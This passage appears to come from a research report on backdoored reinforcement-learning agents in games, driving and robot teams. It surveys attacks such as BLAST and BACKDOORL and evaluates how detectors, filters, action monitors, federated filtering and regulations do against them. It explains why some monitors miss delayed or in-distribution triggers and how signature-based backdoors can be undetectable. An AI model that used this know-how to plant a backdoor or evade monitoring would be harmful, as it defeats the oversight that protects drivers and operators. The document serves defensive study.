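When a backdoor makes an agent lose a game, nobody is physically hurt, and the operator can often undo the result. Rocket League (2026) made anti-cheat software compulsory for online play on PCs in April. If the software detects a violation during a match, it cancels the match without changing anyone's ranking. But software that looks for bots might not notice a player who performs a trigger by hand.

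Studios can also patch an agent after release. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) explain that players may find ways to exploit the goalkeeper and score, and they report retraining it against a particular exploit in two to four hours. Their 2025 tests show that repairs can have side effects. Retraining on one difficult situation raised the goalkeeper's success rate there from 28% to 78%, but lowered its rate in another from 14% to almost zero. A second repair raised the second rate to 60%, and a third repair, for a different situation, lowered it to 49%. A developer would also need to identify the situation that triggers a backdoor before training against it.

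The remaining harm is mostly financial. A studio may lose customers who think ranked matches are unfair, and recovering prize money or a payment for a sold account is harder than correcting a ranking. Players don't get back the time they spent on rigged matches, but this is a small loss compared with a road accident.

Results from games still matter for driving and swarms because much of the evidence comes from games, including BLAST's team failures in StarCraft and SCAB's attacks in Atari. Developers also use training methods tried in games to train robots. Sony AI trained its table-tennis robot, Ace, with a method it had explored with GT Sophy, which gives the critic extra information during training that the finished policy does not receive. Centralised training with decentralised execution relies on the same idea. A weakness in such a method could therefore appear in a physical robot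 even if the robot's policy never played a game.

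## Whether testing, detection and runtime limits would stop it

A developer who knows the trigger can retrain the policy against it, much as EA retrained its goalkeeper against a known exploit. Without that knowledge, the developer has to look for indirect signs of a backdoor, such as odd training data, a sudden loss of reward or unusual actions. Researchers have mostly tested these methods in simulators, on backdoors they had planted themselves.

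### Searching the data and the network

Activation clustering and spectral signatures come from research on image classifiers. Both record the activity of the network's last hidden layer for each example. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups, one of which should contain most of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures gives each example $i$ an outlier score,

$$q_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\right)^2,$$

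where $h_i$ is the layer's activity, $\bar{h}$ is the average activity and $v$ is the direction in which activity varies most. Poisoned examples should have the highest scores.

Fang and colleagues tried both methods on BLAST, their attack through a single team member. They collected 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones from an eight-marine StarCraft team and grouped them by action. Activation clustering did not separate the clean samples from the poisoned ones, and the outlier scores of the two kinds were spread similarly. One possible reason is that BLAST's agent attacks using ordinary moves. A malicious step west produces the same output as a normal one, so the network's activity just before the output may be similar too.

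The methods had more help in the test than a buyer would have. Producing the 950 poisoned samples required performing the trigger, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. A developer who still has the poisoned training data is in a better position.

Chen and colleagues tested two measures that a developer could apply while training on a poisoned driving dataset. Trajectory smoothing evens out the recorded movements, so that sharp patterns have less influence. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits how much any one example can change the network. It shortens each example's gradient $g_i$, the change that the example would make to the weights, to a maximum length $C$, and then adds random noise to the average over a batch of $B$ examples:

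$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

The trigger was two cars passing together. When the target action was sudden braking, smoothing reduced the share of failed drives from 100% to between 21% and 31%, depending on the map. A clean car failed about a fifth of its drives on the two harder maps, so the backdoor may not have caused many of the remaining failures there. A clean car never failed on the easy map, so the attack did cause the 21% of drives that still failed there.

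Even with smoothing, the sudden left turn caused a failure in every drive. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing works poorly on an action that combines steering and speed. Another possible reason is that a car can still arrive if it brakes more gently, but a gentler left turn still takes it off the road.

DP-SGD left the failure rate at 100% for both actions. Chen and colleagues explain that the poisoned drives did not produce unusually large gradients, so there was little for the method to clip. The poisoned drives also made up a tenth of the dataset and all trained the model toward the same response, so limiting each one separately does little to reduce their combined effect.

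### Searching for moves that make the policy lose

A tester can also look for opponent behaviour that makes the policy fail. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyCleanse*, trained a second policy to find such behaviour in agents with BACKDOORL-style backdoors. The suspect policy stays fixed, and the second policy earns a reward whenever the suspect loses some. The second policy acts for $N$ steps (10 against humanoids, 40 against ants), then stays passive for $M = 50$ more while the program adds up the suspect's losses:

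$$R_{sum} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M} R_T(t).$$

$R_T$ is the suspect's reward. For ants, the sign of a trigger is an unusually large loss, and for humanoids it is the suspect falling over. The passive period is necessary because a triggered agent takes time to fail, and detection improved as the period grew to 50 steps.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game, and correctly classified all of them. A single search for a trigger often failed, so they repeated it from 500 random starting conditions. In the hardest cases, 11.6% of searches on backdoored ants and 36.6% on backdoored humanoids found a trigger, while searches on clean agents found none. If searches succeed independently, 25 searches with an 11.6% success rate have a 95% chance of finding at least one trigger.

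In several games, the moves the search found looked similar to the attacker's trigger and made the agent fail in much the same way. To repair the agents, the researchers recorded these failures, replaced the agent's actions with better ones, and retrained it on a mixture of corrected and normal games. This raised win rates by at least 3% more than retraining on normal games alone.

PolicyCleanse covers only two-player contests, and its targets were fairly easy to detect because BACKDOORL trains agents to lose as fast as possible. The search succeeded less often against agents that responded to the trigger by standing still or moving at random.

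BIRD and SHINE are similar methods for single agents and teams. BIRD searches for a change to the observations that causes an abnormal drop in reward. SHINE starts with recordings in which the trigger appeared and works backwards to find the features that led to the bad actions. Both then retrain the policy.

Fang and colleagues ran BIRD on nine backdoored StarCraft teams, one for each combination of three maps and three algorithms. It detected the backdoor in only two, the three-marine team trained with VDN and the team of stalkers and zealots trained with MAPPO. Fang and colleagues blame the missed detections on the delay built into BLAST. BIRD looks for an abnormal drop in reward while its reconstructed trigger is present, but BLAST causes harm after the trigger has ended.

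Another possible explanation is that BIRD never reconstructed BLAST's exact sequence of positions. Running BIRD with the real trigger would show which explanation is right. If the delay is the cause, a longer observation period like PolicyCleanse's might help, since BLAST's attack lasts only 20 to 40 steps. Fang and colleagues report no results for clean teams, so even the two detections could be false alarms.

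### Filtering what the policy observes

Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence in 2022 that comes with a mathematical guarantee and doesn't need to find the trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes how it works. The developer collects observations in a clean environment and calculates the directions in which they vary. These directions form a "safe subspace" $E$. The filter then reduces every new observation $s$ to the part that lies inside $E$, written $P_E s$. If the trigger $f$ lies entirely outside $E$, then $P_E f = 0$ and

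$$\pi(P_E(s+f)) = \pi(P_E s),$$

so the policy acts as if the trigger were absent.

With enough clean samples, the filtered policy is guaranteed to earn close to the best possible return even when the trigger appears. The guarantee assumes that clean observations vary little outside $E$, that the attacker can place triggers only outside $E$, and that the policy is smooth, so that small errors in the filter change its actions only slightly. Gao and colleagues make the same assumptions for Co-Trojan, their attack on agents that exchange policies, so in principle this filter should remove Co-Trojan's trigger.

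The filter's weak point is its assumption that triggers lie outside the safe subspace $E$. In the 2024 study's tests on the Atari game Breakout, the filter neutralised a simple patch but not a trigger resembling normal game content, which fell inside $E$. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to software that controls radio networks and again confines the trigger to the space outside $E$. Under that condition, it reports full recovery with as few as eight clean samples.

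Yu and colleagues found that the filter also reduced scores in three Atari games by 46% to 61% when the trigger was absent. They estimated the safe subspace from ten episodes, or at most 20,000 observations. The 2024 study used 32,768 and reported little harm to normal play, so too few samples may explain the difference.

A behaviour trigger violates the assumption almost by definition. Any realistic set of clean driving data contains cars that pass, brake and change lanes, so the safe subspace includes those movements. A filter that removed them would also hide normal traffic movements from the policy. The method also supports only a single agent, as Yu and colleagues point out. In a team, each agent observes the others, so a change in a teammate's policy could push ordinary observations outside the subspace.

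### Watching the policy's actions

BehaviorGuard, the defence that Yu and colleagues developed, ignores the trigger and monitors the policy's output. At step $t$, the policy gives each of its $K$ possible actions a probability $p_{t,k}$. The developer first records these probabilities in runs known to contain no trigger, and calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each action. In use, the program works out at every step how many standard deviations each probability lies from its mean, $z_{t,k} = (p_{t,k}-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$, with a tiny constant added to $\sigma_k$ to prevent division by zero. The drift score is half the sum of the squares:

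$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{t,1}^2 + z_{t,2}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2\right).$$ As an invented example, take a car that can only brake or drive on. On average it brakes with probability 0.10 and drives on with probability 0.90, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probability of braking rises to 0.15, both terms are one standard deviation from normal and the score is 1. If it rises to 0.90, both are 16 standard deviations away and the score is 256.

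The program flags a step if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores in the clean runs. Whenever the last five steps were all flagged, it replaces the policy's action half of the time with the action the policy took most often at the same point in the clean runs.

A separate calculation flags whole runs as suspicious based on their average drift and share of steps with rare scores. In contests between agents, these two measures caught only 45–52% of triggered games when set to give false alarms in 1% of clean ones. Yu and colleagues added a measure of how abruptly the distribution of scores changes, which raised the share caught to 88–92%. In cooperative teams, one shared alarm can correct the actions of every agent.

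The table compares winning rates in the team and two-player experiments. The trigger is present in every column except the first.

| Attack and setting | No trigger | No defence | Plain retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARNet, QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 82.6% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| MARNet, COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 82.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% | 94.2% |
| BACKDOORL, You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
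| BACKDOORL, Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| BACKDOORL, Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard almost completely undid the attacks without retraining the policy. In single-agent games, its preparation and 1,000 test episodes took 35 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for SHINE.

The program would work much less well on open roads. The score compares each action with an average over all situations, so a real emergency stop would score 256 in the example above, the same as a malicious one. If the stop lasted more than five steps, the program would replace about half of the later braking commands with whatever the car usually did at that point in a drive. Choosing the replacement action by elapsed time can work in a game that always starts from similar positions, but the most common action forty seconds into a drive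 is unrelated to whether a pedestrian is in front of the car.

At ten decisions per second, a delay of five flagged steps lasts half a second, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres. If 1% of ordinary trips triggered a false alarm, a fleet making 10,000 such trips a day would have 100 false alarms a day. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require new clean baselines, and traffic changes constantly. *PolicyGuard*, another step-by-step check, also assumes that the developer has a clean environment for testing.

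The score requires a list of separate actions, but steering is continuous. Yu and colleagues list continuous actions as future work, although BACKDOORL's simulated bodies already use them, and the published formulas don't make clear how the score works there. Yu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence by training the backdoored policy to keep its drift low. An attacker who controls all of training, as their threat model assumes, could try this.

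### Why BIRD could miss BLAST but repair a similar attack

Yu and colleagues also tested the defences against a cooperative attack modelled on BLAST. They measured how much of the lost performance each one restored:

$$\text{mitigation rate} = \frac{W_{defended} - W_{triggered}}{W_{clean} - W_{triggered}}.$$

BIRD restored 82%, SHINE 84% and BehaviorGuard 95%. BIRD's result and its failure to detect BLAST in seven of nine teams can both be true, because Fang and colleagues checked whether BIRD raised an alarm, while Yu and colleagues checked how well the team played after BIRD had retrained it. Retraining can weaken a backdoor that the detector never identified. In the MARNet tests, plain retraining with no search for a trigger restored about 79% of the lost wins under both algorithms.

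This does little to help a developer who relies on the detector, because without an alarm they have no reason to start the repair. Retraining every policy from an outside supplier as a precaution would remove the need for an alarm, but the results vary. Plain retraining restored between 31% and 70% of the wins lost to BACKDOORL, and in Pong it cut the score without the trigger from 16.9 to 7.1.

BIRD restored between 76% and 83% of the wins lost to BACKDOORL, whose triggers are movements. Chen and colleagues did not try it on their driving attack because they considered such defences suitable only for static patches. The BACKDOORL result suggests that this view may be too strict, but nobody has shown whether BIRD would protect a car.

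### Filtering updates from a fleet

In federated training, vehicles learn separately and send updates to a server, which combines them into a shared policy. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, propose SecApp, a method for filtering out malicious updates. The vehicles practise in digital twins, which are detailed simulations based on data from a real road, in this case drone recordings of a stretch of Interstate 695 in Baltimore.

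In each round, vehicle $k$ sends a gradient $\mu_t^k$, and there are $K$ vehicles in total. The server first looks for gradients that lie within a distance $\psi$ of more than half of all the gradients:

$$\left|\left\{k' : \lVert \mu_t^{k'} - \mu_t^k \rVert \le \psi\right\}\right| > \frac{K}{2}.$$

From these it picks the most central one, $\mu_t^{\mathcal{S}}$. It then goes back to the full set and keeps every gradient that has not moved too far from the previous round's average, $\mu_{t-1}$:

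$$\lVert \mu_t^k - \mu_{t-1} \rVert \le \lambda \lVert \mu_t^{\mathcal{S}} - \mu_{t-1} \rVert.$$

The average of the remaining gradients updates the shared policy. The main tests used ten agents, two of them malicious, and $\lambda = 10$.

Zhang and colleagues adapted BACKDOORL, MARNet and a third attack, BadRL, to this setting. When the server averaged all the updates, the attacks succeeded 82% to 90% of the time. With SecApp, they succeeded about 3% of the time and the cars avoided every collision. Several simpler methods also prevented all collisions. With one of them, which takes the median of each number across the updates, the attacks succeeded 6% to 10% of the time. SecApp's advantage was clearer against attacks that aim to ruin the shared policy, where each of the other methods failed at least once.

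SecApp's convergence theorem shows that if fewer than half of the vehicles are malicious, training settles near a point where small changes no longer improve the average return. A policy near such a point can still contain a backdoor, because a rare trigger barely affects the average.

The majority rule also offers no protection when all the vehicles train with the same tampered component, such as a simulator or code library. The poisoned updates will then agree with one another, and the filter may reject an honest update as the outlier. The tests were limited to vehicles that control only their acceleration, using eight numbers that describe the cars in front and behind.

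### Backdoors that no practical test could find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors in classifiers are infeasible to detect. One of their constructions adds a hidden check to a model for a digital signature, the kind software companies use to prove a file is theirs. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor. The proof therefore assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, as much of internet security does.

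A tester who could read the model's structure might notice the added check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, another way of building the backdoor keeps it hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This method applies only to particular learning methods that use random features.

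These results do not directly cover policies that act over time. An attacker with exact control over many input values might be able to use the signature method against a policy. Encoding a signature in a car's movements would be much harder, because noisy sensors would have to register those movements almost perfectly.

The proof weakens Yu and colleagues' claim that backdoored policies inevitably show drift even without a trigger. If someone built the signature check into a policy, its action probabilities would match the original's on every input a tester could realistically find. The drift that BehaviorGuard relies on may therefore be a side effect of planting backdoors by poisoning, not a feature of all backdoors.

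### Limiting the damage

A developer can also limit what a backdoored policy is able to do, whether or not anyone has detected the backdoor. A separate program could measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and brake regardless of what the policy wants. If the car closes on the one in front at speed $v$, the program reacts after a delay $t_r$, and the brakes slow the car at rate $b$, it has to act before the gap shrinks to

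$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

In the simulated insurance attack on a traffic-smoothing car, the gap was 2.17 metres when the backdoored car accelerated, and the cars collided at a relative speed of about 2.5 metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay would require a gap $d$ of about 1 metre, so there was enough room to prevent the crash if the car in front held its speed.

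A collision check is less useful against a sudden turn into oncoming traffic, because braking one car does not stop the other. It also can't prevent the backdoor from braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end crash. It does nothing about a backdoor that causes traffic jams, leaves ground unsearched or loses games, where there may be no collision to prevent. The safety controller on Huang and colleagues' TurtleBot did not stop their backdoor. A collision check would not normally forbid that backdoor's target behaviours, such as turning or stopping.

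A runtime check has to be separate from the policy. *PNAct* (2025) describes a backdoored policy, trained under safety constraints, that acts safely in normal states and unsafely when the trigger appears. Training a policy to be safe therefore doesn't replace a separate check. The check could also fail if it used the same compromised sensor software as the policy or arrived in the same tampered update.

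Staged updates send a new policy to a few vehicles before the rest. If 20 cars try it for 30 days and other vehicles pass each of them 100 times a day, there will be 60,000 encounters. A trigger as common as two cars passing together (0.13% of passing events) would appear about 78 times. The operator would probably notice the failures and stop the release, but only after some of the 20 cars had crashed. A trigger that occurs once in 6.25 million encounters would have only a 1% chance of appearing, and an attacker could wait for the full release before using the trigger. Keeping the previous version ready would still shorten the disruption once someone discovered the backdoor, provided that version was clean.

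Running separately trained policies within one fleet makes fleet-wide failures less likely, but it does not reduce the expected number of backdoored units. If each policy has an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, then on average 1% of the fleet is affected, whether the operator uses one policy or four. With four policies, the chance that the whole fleet is affected falls from 1% to one in 100 million, while the chance that some of it is affected rises to almost 4%. This is a good trade for cars that drive separately, but it could be a bad one for a team that a single backdoored member can ruin, as in BLAST, because using four suppliers raises the chance of having such a member.

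### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. Carmakers must run a cybersecurity management system that the authorities have certified and show how they manage risks from their suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes tampering with software before an otherwise sound update, which would cover a swapped policy file. The list as originally adopted does not mention poisoned training data, and the regulation sets no test for backdoors in a neural network.

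UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates from tampering, keep track of software versions and assess whether an update affects safety. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules would make it harder to swap a policy file on its way to the cars. They would not catch a policy that someone poisoned during development, because a valid signature on an update shows who sent it and not what the network has learned. The regulation also doesn't require staged release.

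The US Commerce Department issued a connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. From model year 2027, it prohibits the sale of new passenger vehicles with connectivity or automated-driving software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The rule could keep out a hostile supplier from either country, but it does not require anyone to examine a model for poisoning. It also largely exempts open-source software and would not affect a dishonest supplier elsewhere.

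The EU AI Act addresses the problem most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components and tools. Most free and open-source components and tools are exempt from this requirement.

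Neither article applies directly to most road vehicles, because Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws from most of the Act. The Act instead amends those laws to make the European Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI. Until the Commission writes those rules, a carmaker's main duties on poisoned models come from the two UN regulations. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its high-risk categories do not include game opponents.

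The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A learned system that set motorway speed limits in the EU, like the one on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, could therefore have to meet the Act's requirement to guard against poisoning, even though the cars on the road would not.
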